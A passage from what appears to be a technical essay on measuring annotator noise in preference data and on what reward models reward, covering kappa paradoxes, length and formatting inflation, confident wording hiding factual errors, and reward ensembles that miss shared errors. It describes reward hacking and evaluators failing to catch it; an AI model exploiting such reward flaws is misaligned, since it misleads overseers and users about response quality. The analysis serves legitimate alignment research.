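Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) found it in diagnoses of personality disorders. Two clinicians agreed about antisocial personality disorder in 17 of 19 patients. Both diagnosed it in one patient, and neither diagnosed it in the other 16. Kappa was 0.44 and AC1 was 0.87. In another pair, one clinician diagnosed dependent personality disorder in one of ten patients and the other diagnosed it in none, so they agreed on 90% of patients, but kappa was 0.

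Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, recommend AC1 because it stays close to the percentage of agreement. But this also means that two raters who call every response coherent have an AC1 of 1, even if neither could recognize an incoherent one. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing AC1 with kappa or interpreting both on the same scale.

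In the example, kappa equals the reliability of one rater's labels. When 95% of responses are coherent, only a quarter of the variance in the labels comes from real differences in coherence, because the responses vary less while the raters make as many errors as before.

In Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, the weight that pay puts on a measure falls as the variance of its noise rises, however much the work itself varies. A rater deciding how much to discount an uncertain impression should instead use its reliability, which depends on both the noise and the variation in the work. A low kappa for coherence might therefore lead a sensible rater to give coherence less weight, but it doesn't show that judgments of coherence contain large errors.

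### Errors in points

Quadratic weighted kappa is one minus the average squared difference between two raters' scores, divided by what that average would be if their scores were paired at random. If raters have the same average and spread, and their errors are independent with variance $v$, this becomes

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{2v}{2(T + v)} = \frac{T}{T+v},$$

where $T$ is the variance of the real differences. Multiplying $1-\kappa$ by the total variance of the ratings therefore gives $v$. The table applies this to the final *HelpSteer2* figures.

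| Quality | Kappa | Standard deviation of ratings | Implied standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.58 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.58 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Coherence has almost the lowest kappa but the smallest error. Its kappa is low because nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. The error estimates assume that the published standard deviations describe individual ratings. If they describe averages of three ratings instead, the error is between 0.61 and 0.67 points for all five qualities.

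These figures are rough because scores near the top of the scale leave little room for upward error, and a point of coherence may not be comparable to a point of correctness. But the large differences in kappa come mostly from how much the responses varied, so they are poor evidence about whether annotators judged correctness or verbosity with more noise.

### Removing disputed responses

Filtering can raise kappa without making the raters more accurate. If developers discard the 18% of responses on which the two raters in the coherence example disagree, kappa rises to 1 because the raters agree on everything that remains. The share of wrong labels also falls, from 10% to about 1%. This improvement depends on the raters' errors being independent, because the filter keeps any mistake that both raters make.

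In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the individual *HelpSteer2* ratings, including those for samples omitted from the released dataset. They inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores, and found a kappa of 0.389 for agreement between annotators. The kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, where four people compared each pair.

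By contrast, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for direct comparisons. This was calculated after keeping only the three closest judgments of each pair and dropping pairs where even those differed by more than 2 points. Filtering doesn't explain the whole gap, since the annotators and the question also differed, but it means the higher figure measures agreement within a selected set of judgments rather than between two ordinary annotators.

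### Newer ratings of separate qualities

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had three trained annotators rate 5,364 responses from nine language models. They report Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters, and how often all three annotators agreed.

| Quality | All three agree | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
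| Correctness | 90% | 0.31 |
| Conciseness | 88% | 0.15 |
| Logical robustness | 87% | 0.14 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 83% | 0.15 |
| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 |
| Completeness | 67% | 0.47 |

The two measures give nearly opposite rankings of the qualities by noise from the same ratings. Most responses scored high on conciseness and logic, so annotators could agree on those qualities without distinguishing good responses from bad ones.

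Annotators also agree more about some visible qualities than others. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park et al., 2026) studied Korean-language assistants for cars. Kappa was 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 for whether a response kept to each of three levels of politeness, which Korean marks largely in verb endings. It was 0.82 for the handling of harmful requests, but only 0.33 for asking a clarifying question when one was needed. For conciseness, alpha was 0.27, because people can easily see how long a response is but disagree about how long it should be. Annotators can therefore judge format reliably when a rule defines it, but much less reliably when they have to decide whether there is too much of it.

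The *LoCar* figures are based on 31 to 101 examples per quality, after some examples were excluded. In the first round, annotators disagreed on 696 of 1,908 examples mainly because the definitions were ambiguous. Jeong and colleagues removed the affected examples and ran a second round with clearer definitions.

Clearer definitions can raise agreement by changing what people rate. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe a study of television violence whose researchers worked hard to get their coders to agree. The resulting rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

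### Perception, direction and weight

Two people can disagree about a pair of responses because they perceive different amounts of a quality, because one wants more of it and the other wants less, or because they care about it to different degrees. In the notation of the earlier sections, rater $k$ prefers the first response when

$$\sum_j w_{kj}\,(\Delta_j + \nu_{kj}) > 0.$$

The error $\nu_{kj}$ is a mistake in perceiving quality $j$. The sign of $w_{kj}$ shows whether the rater wants more of that quality, and its size shows how much the quality counts. Only random variation in $\nu_{kj}$ is measurement noise.

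When comparing the two answers about boiling water on Everest, a rater who thinks 85 °C is correct has misjudged accuracy. Two raters who both notice the four paragraphs may disagree about whether they are a strength. Two others may agree that the long answer is wrong but more detailed, while one cares mainly about the number and the other about the explanation.

How often raters agree on the overall choice doesn't show whether they weigh qualities differently or make errors in perceiving them. Suppose responses differ in accuracy and detail, independently and with equal variance. If one rater gives them weights of 1 and 0.5 and another gives them 0.5 and 1, the two agree on 80% of pairs even if neither makes errors of perception. Two raters with identical weights also agree on 80% of pairs if each perceives both qualities with a reliability of 0.8. Two error-free raters who value accuracy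 equally but want opposite amounts of detail agree on only half of pairs.

Asking raters about each quality separately removes most of the effect of how they weight the qualities. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used MultiPref's separate scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They predicted that a rater would prefer any response that scored better on at least one of these qualities and worse on none, since such a response wins under any set of positive weights. Predictions from a rater's own scores contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When the predictions used the average of the other raters' scores instead, the figure was 28.8%.

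Different weights can't explain that increase, so the raters must have scored the qualities themselves differently. These differences aren't necessarily noise, since raters may understand helpfulness differently, or they may pick a winner first and then score it higher on every quality, which would also explain the suspiciously low 0.6%.

Annotators do seem to weight qualities differently when they judge fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of stories on five qualities and overall. A regression for each student estimated how well each quality predicted the overall choice. Two students gave relatively heavy weight to engagement and authenticity, while two others gave substantial weight to most of the qualities. These weights are uncertain because each regression estimated five of them from only 60 choices.

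The paper attributes much of the low agreement on overall preference, where kappa was 0.035, to these different weights. But agreement on the separate qualities was also close to chance, from 0.016 for narrative complexity to 0.184 for empathy, so the students must also have disagreed about the qualities themselves. Part of the reason is that the stories differed little. In an earlier study with a wider range of stories, the average rating of a group of readers had a reliability of 0.60, compared with about 0.27 here for an average of five readers. All seven students agreed on three pairs, but this is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that they could recognize clear differences, because seven people choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 60.

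### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes in pairs where annotators had preferred different responses, leaving out cases where all the preferences were slight. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of *HelpSteer2*. Three of the researchers examined 50 pairs from each dataset, often assigning several causes to one pair. These were the most frequent:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
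|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but their method probably undercounts mistakes, because they inferred the causes from the responses, and a difference in length is easier to notice than a subtle factual error that some annotators missed. Pairs on which annotators agree may also differ in length, so the percentages don't show how much verbosity contributes to disagreement.

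Disagreement about whether more of a quality is better affects a reward model differently from noise. If 60% of raters want more detail and 40% want less, equally strongly, the average weight on detail is only a fifth of what either group gives it. For close comparisons, a reward model learns roughly that average, and the weights on other qualities barely change. When raters take their noisy impressions at face value, all the weights shrink together. Opposing tastes can therefore lower the weight on one quality alone, as the multitask model predicts noise will, even if everyone perceives the responses perfectly.

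People also disagree with themselves. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 683 pairs of ratings from PRISM, a dataset with scores up to 100. In each pair, the same person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. The researchers then classified 44 cases in which the exchanges were identical.

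Among people who had already contradicted themselves, the researchers attributed 57% of cases to non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 32% were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next. The researchers attributed 9% to measurement problems, such as careless reading, and a single case to a genuine but unsettled preference. These reasons are the researchers' interpretation.

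Non-attitudes and constructed preferences would both make annotators' choices less predictable, even if annotators perceived accuracy and tone without noise. An annotator with a non-attitude has no real preference, which adds randomness to the overall score. An annotator with a constructed preference forms it while judging, so they may perceive the same answer identically twice but weigh its qualities differently each time.

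Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent raters' scores skew in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half. Excluding the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A ceiling effect could explain some of this pattern, because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

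Inattention is a more direct source of noise. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of responses so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them. Annotators skipped the later parts of responses more often than the earlier parts. Those who reread a response tended to agree more with others, but agreement was lower when reading took longer, probably because those choices were harder. Someone who skips the end of a long answer can still see that it is long but can't notice a mistake there. Skipping would make judgments of accuracy noisier than judgments of length, which is an assumption of the multitask argument.

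### Data that would isolate noise

When the same person judges one quality of the same response twice, lasting differences between people don't affect the gap between the two scores. Suppose the average squared difference between a person's two accuracy scores is 2. Half of that, 1, is the noise variance. If the average squared difference between two people's scores is 5, half of that is 2.5, of which 1 is noise and 1.5 comes from lasting differences, such as strictness or what they take accuracy to mean. The second judgment should come long enough after the first that people don't remember their answer. PRISM's repeated scores don't allow this calculation for accuracy because they are overall ratings, which also change when people weigh qualities differently.

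Repeated ratings can't reveal a mistake that an annotator makes every time, so researchers also need to compare annotators with experts. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had a more experienced team rate 210 of their responses. For conciseness, 95% of the ordinary annotators' ratings fell within the range of the experts' ratings, but the two groups' average scores correlated at only 0.12. Nearly all the responses were concise, so annotators could match the experts without distinguishing more concise responses from less concise ones. The sample has to vary in the quality being studied. To judge accuracy, the experts must also know the subject or have time to check the facts.

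Researchers can create that variation by altering one quality and keeping the rest of the response the same. Spiliopoulou and colleagues did something similar to catch careless annotators. They reversed the word order in sentences, deleted up to a third of the characters, or paired responses with the wrong prompts. Annotators passed more than 97% of these checks, but the flaws were too obvious for that rate to show how well people judge ordinary responses.

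A subtler test would change only the temperature in the Everest answer, from 70 °C to 85 °C. The average drop in accuracy ratings would measure raters' sensitivity to the error, and the variation in that drop when the same people repeat the test would measure the noise in their judgments. Changing only the tone would measure bias. The assertiveness experiments in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* came close to doing this.

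## Are the qualities that annotators judge poorly the ones that get neglected?

An early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), seems to fit the multitask prediction well. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that annotators agreed least about whether a response contained factual errors, and that such errors had little effect on overall scores. Annotators agreed most about whether a response refused a reasonable request, and refusals lowered overall scores the most.

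### Agreement and weight in the 2023 study

The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by four language models of the time. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, and another rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

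Annotators agreed less about factual errors (Gwet's AC1 of 0.64) than about refusals (0.94). Refusal also got the largest weight in the regression, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request got much smaller ones. Four kinds of error got no weight, but each occurred in less than 1% of texts, so the regression could hardly have detected an effect.

AC1 is a poor measure of noise when errors are rare. Two annotators who each flagged 3% of texts at random would have an AC1 of 0.94, and if they each flagged 16%, it would be 0.63. Refusals are surely easier to spot than factual errors, but refusals could score 0.94 and factual errors 0.64 simply because annotators flagged factual errors more often.

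The weights have other explanations too. Raters would penalize refusals more even if they perceived both kinds of error perfectly, because a refusal leaves the user with nothing, whereas an answer with one wrong detail may still be useful. The regression also used crowdworkers' error labels instead of the true errors. Noise in those labels would shrink the estimated weight on factual errors even if the people who gave the overall scores had noticed every mistake.

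### Confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers again checked the responses for errors. The researchers labeled about 60 responses in each style themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of response | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
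|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found twice as many errors in authoritative responses as in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found less than a third as many. With so few expert labels, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. But even if the true rates were equal, crowdworkers should not have found fewer errors in authoritative responses.

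Random error would not depend on tone, so this is measurement bias. The crowdworkers' overall shortfall is also one-sided, but part of it may have begun as random inattention, because majority voting can turn random oversights into a consistent underestimate. The study used the majority label of four annotators. If each annotator independently catches 20% of errors, the majority catches only about 10%, counting ties as half.

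The experiment can't show whether crowdworkers relied on tone instead of checking facts or would have trusted confident text anyway. The instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they were paid £0.60 per pair and their median earnings were above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to check two responses for seven kinds of error, so they probably looked up very little.

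Crowdworkers' general impression of a response also affected their judgment of its facts. As an attention check, the first experiment included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, though neither judgment should depend on the prompt.

The study provides little evidence about what training does. It compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Command at the same rated quality. But the two models differ in size, developer and training data, and the study did not include versions of them from before preference training. It therefore can't establish that RLHF caused the difference, or that accuracy lagged behind assertiveness.

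### Length grows although annotators disagree about it

Length is the most obvious counterexample to the prediction. Annotators for *HelpSteer2* agreed less about verbosity than about correctness, yet the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO training doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length on a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an older result from *A Long Way to Go*, in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over training on sample answers.

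The estimated errors for verbosity and correctness were about equal, which gives no reason to expect length to grow more than accuracy, even if some of the verbosity error is real disagreement about how long a response should be rather than noise.

A better reply is that the reward model's noise matters, rather than the annotators'. In the earlier calculation, a reward model that measured accuracy poorly shifted weight to a correlated cue that was easy to measure. Length may be such a cue.

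Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, provide some support for this. They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM, and did the same with Community Alignment, another dataset of conversations about values. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets and absent from five. On comparisons absent from training, the reward models tended to favor longer, more complex responses and those that complied with the request. They often got exceptions to these patterns right only after training on them. In PRISM, the comparisons that required the most memorization included many in which the preferred response was brief, sometimes a single word.

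Reward models therefore seem to fall back on easily detected features when responses are unfamiliar. But Verhoeven and colleagues did not measure how precisely the reward models detected each quality, and they describe their results as associations rather than causes. Another strong influence in PRISM was which of 21 language models had written a response. The reward models favored the style of models that people usually liked, a subtler cue than length.

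How precisely a reward model measures length also doesn't determine how much it rewards length. The newer reward models that penalize verbosity can presumably measure length as well as older ones. According to *One Bias After Another*, developers trained them on data curated to remove the preference for verbose responses, and some now score concise wrong answers above correct ones. *PIKA* (2025) reports a milder preference for length. Across 5,000 prompts with five responses each, length and reward correlated at 0.31, and the longest response received the highest reward on 31% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

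The reply also changes the prediction, because annotator disagreement is the wrong thing to measure if the reward model's noise is what matters.

### Five features tested separately

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) altered responses one feature at a time to separate features that usually occur together. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims with little detail). GPT-4o rewrote a response to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites reduces the chance that a difference comes from rewriting itself.

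Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four public reward models scored the same responses. On average, more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the reward models' preferences.

| Feature | Agreement among annotators | How often people preferred more of it | How often reward models preferred more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 81% | about 90% | about 90% |
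| Length | 72% | 34% | 60% |
| Jargon | 77% | 21% | 48% |
| Sycophancy | 74% | about 50% | slightly less |
| Vagueness | 86% | much less than reward models | about 61% |

The agreement figures make agreement seem stronger than it was. A unanimous vote counts as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people guessing at random would score 75%, or 71% if they also chose "tie" a third of the time. Agreement about length was close to chance. The figure for vagueness can't be compared with the others, because the researchers judged those pairs themselves. Many of the questions concerned language-processing research and required expert knowledge.

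Reward models overvalued length but rewarded lists about as much as people did. Annotator agreement doesn't explain this pattern. If it did, lists would be overvalued and length undervalued. The reward models' own precision doesn't explain it either, because lists are as easy to detect as length.

The training data partly explain this. In a sample of the comparisons used to train the reward models, the response with a list won 65.5% of the time when the other had none. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, although people in the experiment usually chose the version with less of it. Responses with technical terms may often be better in other ways, which would teach a reward model to score the terms themselves highly.

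The vagueness result is harder to interpret because the reward models may have been responding to format. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague version is a long series of labeled points, while the specific version is in ordinary paragraphs. Commercial language models acting as judges also differed from the reward models on sycophancy, choosing the more sycophantic version 75–85% of the time.

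Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by training them further on counterexamples. They made between 500 and 1,000 for each feature by adding more of that feature to the rejected response in existing comparisons. Afterward, the reward models disagreed with the human majority less often about vagueness (by 23 percentage points) and jargon (by 17). The changes for length (−3), lists (+5) and sycophancy (+4) were too small to distinguish from zero. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

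The counterexamples removed much of the excess reward for jargon by changing which responses won, without making annotators more reliable. This suggests that the excess came at least partly from associations in the data, however noisy the annotators' judgments were.

### What the data reward and what training changes

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance, whereas Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for features that predicted people's choices. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a numerical representation of text into features that a language model can then try to describe in words. They estimated each feature's effect on a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

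Annotators consistently rewarded formatting. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points. RLHF could therefore increase formatting simply because most annotators like it. In the HH-RLHF dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the chance of winning by 14 points.

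Movva and colleagues also estimated how the weights in Community Alignment varied from person to person.

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation across annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Financial or economic framing avoided | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 |

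The features that annotators disagreed about most were also among those with the largest weights. For example, about 18% of annotators preferred prose to lists, while most preferred lists. This contradicts the prediction if disagreement counts as noise, but people can't disagree much about a feature that nobody cares about. The disagreement about lists is also about what people want, since anyone can see whether a response contains one.

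Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, so their study can't be used to compare formatting with accuracy. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) lists factual accuracy and ethical reasoning among the features that reward models associate with preferred responses. Its examples show that such features earn some reward, but not how much they earn compared with style.

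A reward model also can't learn a weight for a quality unless the paired responses differ in it. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that the two responses differed in structured formatting in 71% of pairs from general arena data and 20% of pairs from PRISM. A reward model can therefore learn more about formatting from one dataset than from another, even if annotators judge it equally well in both.

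Estimates for single features deserve some caution, because a feature that seems to earn reward may only be correlated with an unmeasured one that does. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) looked for 15 meaningful qualities in language-model responses, but these accounted for only about 6% of the variation between responses.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied what training itself changes inside two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They kept each model fixed and trained a small add-on that could strengthen or weaken its internal features, which they again identified with a sparse autoencoder. A language model classified some features as related to style, such as punctuation and lists, and others as related to honesty, safety and ethics.

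Preference optimization increased the share of active features that concerned style by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one. The share concerning honesty, safety and ethics fell by 44% and 54%. The researchers switched off the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time and measured how much of the improvement in the training objective disappeared.

| Changes switched off | Improvement lost, 2B model | Improvement lost, 9B model |
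|---|---|---|
| Style features | 58% | 21% |
| Honesty, safety and ethics features | 1% | 6% |

Style evidently did more to satisfy the preference data. But those data came from AI judges, so random errors by human annotators can't directly explain the result. Also, the features for honesty and ethics concern how a model represents those topics, not whether its answers are correct.

Truthfulness was not consistently neglected when Ferrao and colleagues applied preference optimization. When they trained new add-ons that couldn't alter style features, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8 in the larger one. Fine-tuning the whole model with the same preference method raised the smaller model's score from 55.8 to 61.4 but lowered the larger one's from 61.0 to 59.4.

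The add-ons also badly damaged the models. In a general test of response quality, the larger model's win rate fell from 35% to 0.2%. The training method had no KL penalty, which the researchers suspect let the add-on push style features to extremes. Ordinary preference training may rely less on style.

### Cheap changes and missing knowledge

Formatting may increase more than accuracy because it is easier to change. A language model can put almost any answer into a list, but it can't reliably state a fact it has not learned. In the multitask model, too, an agent puts more effort into the easier of two tasks when the pay is the same, regardless of measurement noise.

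Suppose a base policy always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, never answers 25 correctly, and answers each of the other 15 correctly half the time. Its accuracy is 67.5%. On every question, it uses a list in 30% of its responses, whether or not they are correct. Suppose also that the reward model measures both qualities perfectly and gives one point for a correct answer and one for a list. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exact solution raises the use of lists from 30% to 76%, but accuracy only from 67.5% to 73.2%. Further optimization could not raise accuracy above 75%, because the base policy never answers 25 of the questions correctly.

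Training can use only the variation among responses to the same question. The average variance among those responses is 0.04 for accuracy and 0.21 for lists. Across all responses, the variances are nearly equal, at 0.22 for accuracy and 0.21 for lists, because most of the variation in accuracy is between questions. A researcher who corrected only for the variation across all responses could therefore miss this difference. Researchers need several responses to each prompt to measure it.

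Models may often write longer responses because it is an easy way to earn reward, even when they could earn it without the extra length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that standard training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses. With a method that scales the reward according to length, the model's score on the same benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average response grew by only seven tokens.

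A model can make fewer factual errors without learning anything new by claiming less, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain its errors. In the 2023 experiment on tone, the same models made about half as many factual errors when they answered cautiously as when they answered authoritatively, according to the researchers' labels. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious responses were usually shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But annotators gave these responses the lowest quality ratings. Some of the low ratings were probably deserved, because the instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

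## Does disagreement among reward models predict which behaviors grow?

A single reward model gives each response one score, so a developer can't tell how noisy the score is. An ensemble of reward models trained for the same purpose makes some of the noise visible, because its members score the same response differently. If noise determines what grows in training, qualities that all members reward alike should grow more than qualities they disagree about. The main evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?* (2023), in which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained policies on ensembles and tracked several visible behaviors.

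### Twenty-five reward models per task

The researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The copies at each size differed only in their random seed. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models for two tasks, helpful dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts, learned from human preferences. The third task was to write news summaries that the article supports, and its reward models learned from labels of whether one text follows from another.

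On held-out data, the 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but their scores diverged under optimization. In one test, one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries of each post, and the other reward models scored its choices. The choices beat an average summary by 2.21 points when scored by the model that picked them, by 1.96 points when scored by reward models built on the same pretrained copy, and by 1.68 points when scored by those built on other copies.

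The correlation between the scores of two reward models with different pretraining is the ratio of 1.68 to 2.21, or 0.76, if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. So the two models share about three quarters of the variation in scores. The shared part includes real quality, but also any errors that both models make.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the average score of five reward models, each built on a different pretrained copy. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but roughly half of the trained policy's responses were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest string of characters they shared with the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the policy took both far beyond anything in the data. Training for factual support made news summaries shorter and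 removed numbers from them, presumably because summaries with fewer claims tend to contain fewer errors.

The researchers conclude that the ensemble could not prevent these changes because all its members rewarded them. That conclusion is well supported for the summaries, which changed in the same way when the researchers trained policies on individual members. It is less certain for lists, which rose to about half of responses for only three of the five members.

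### Two explanations for the same result

These results fit the multitask prediction if disagreement among reward models counts as measurement noise. The reward models agreed about length and copying, so by that measure both had low noise, and both grew. The results also fit a Goodhart account in which the reward models share an error. If they all overvalue length, averaging their scores doesn't remove the error, and optimization favors longer outputs.

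The plain average does not penalize disagreement, but it can still link agreement to growth. Suppose that neither length nor jargon makes a response better. Five reward models all give length a weight of 0.5, while their weights on jargon are 0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. A policy trained on the first reward model alone would increase both. The ensemble's average weights are 0.5 for length and 0 for jargon, so a policy trained on the ensemble would increase only length. Disagreement predicts which quality grows here because the reward models' opposite errors on jargon cancel in the average.

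Eisenstein and colleagues also chose the behaviors by looking for dramatic changes after training. Such a search finds behaviors that grew, and in an ensemble those will mostly be ones that several members reward. To test the prediction, researchers would also need to check whether behaviors that the members disagreed about grew less.

Overall disagreement among the reward models increased during training, even as the policies moved toward features that the reward models rewarded alike. The researchers measured disagreement every 2,000 steps by sampling five summaries of each post and comparing how pairs of reward models ranked them. Disagreement grew most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining.

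Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the policy producing responses unlike the training data. Another possible cause is that the responses became more alike in the qualities that all the reward models scored highly. Once every summary is long, length no longer helps to rank them. If the common part of the scores has a variance of 3 across summaries and each reward model's individual part has a variance of 1, two reward models correlate at 0.75. If training reduces the common variance to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5, although the individual errors are no larger. Coherence had a low kappa in *HelpSteer2* for the same reason.

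Coste and colleagues measured disagreement in points, which avoids this problem. As they trained a policy to maximize the average score of five reward models, the variance among the models' scores for whole responses rose by a factor of about 2.5 with mislabeled training data and almost 3 without it.

### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that reward models share from those they make individually. In a simple version, reward model $k$ gives a response the score

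$$r_k = q + z + u_k,$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $z$ is an error that all members make, and $u_k$ is an error specific to one member. If the errors are independent and there are $J$ members, then

$$\text{variance of the average score's error} = \mathrm{Var}(z) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},$$

$$\text{expected ensemble variance} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The first formula includes all of the shared error, and the second includes none of it. Ensemble variance therefore measures only the errors that differ between members, which are the errors that averaging reduces.

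Suppose five reward models all overrate responses that contain lists, which gives their shared error a variance of 4, while their individual errors each have a variance of 0.25. In a second ensemble, the shared error has a variance of 0.25 and the individual errors each have a variance of 4. In both ensembles, true quality has a variance of 1, and quality and errors are normally distributed.

| | High shared error | High individual error |
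|---|---|---|
| Shared error variance | 4 | 0.25 |
| Individual error variance | 0.25 | 4 |
| Expected ensemble variance | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Variance of the average score's error | 4.05 | 1.05 |
| Gain in true quality from best-of-16 | 0.79 | 1.23 |
| Gain in error from best-of-16 | 3.18 | 1.30 |

The members of the first ensemble disagree one-sixteenth as much as those of the second, but the first ensemble's scores are much less reliable. Best-of-16 selection on those scores mainly favors lists, yet a developer who trusted the members' agreement would think they were the safest scores to optimize. Expanding each ensemble to 100 members would reduce the error variance to 0.29 in the second but leave it at 4.00 in the first.

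Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. If every reward model scores lists 2 points higher, lists may really make responses 2 points better, or all the reward models may overvalue them by 2 points. The scores are identical in both cases. The results on lists and length are ambiguous in the same way, since the five reward models could agree because they measure precisely or because they share an error.

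Researchers therefore need an outside measure of quality, but that measure has errors too. If they compare an ensemble with a stronger judge, any random error by the judge shifts all the members' apparent errors together, so it looks like an error the members share. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, because only the members' real shared error would appear in both comparisons. Such measures are hard to find for ordinary responses. Afrin and Shihab tried two judges from different model families, whose scores correlated at 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

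Their estimates suggest that shared error is common. In one test, averaging four judges reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 judges with independent errors would have. The true figure may be somewhat higher than 1.5, since the researchers measured error against another language-model judge.

### Disagreement about a response and about a quality

The ensemble variance of a response's score is also the wrong quantity for testing the multitask prediction, which concerns separate qualities. Using the earlier approximation, reward model $k$ scores a response to prompt $x$ as

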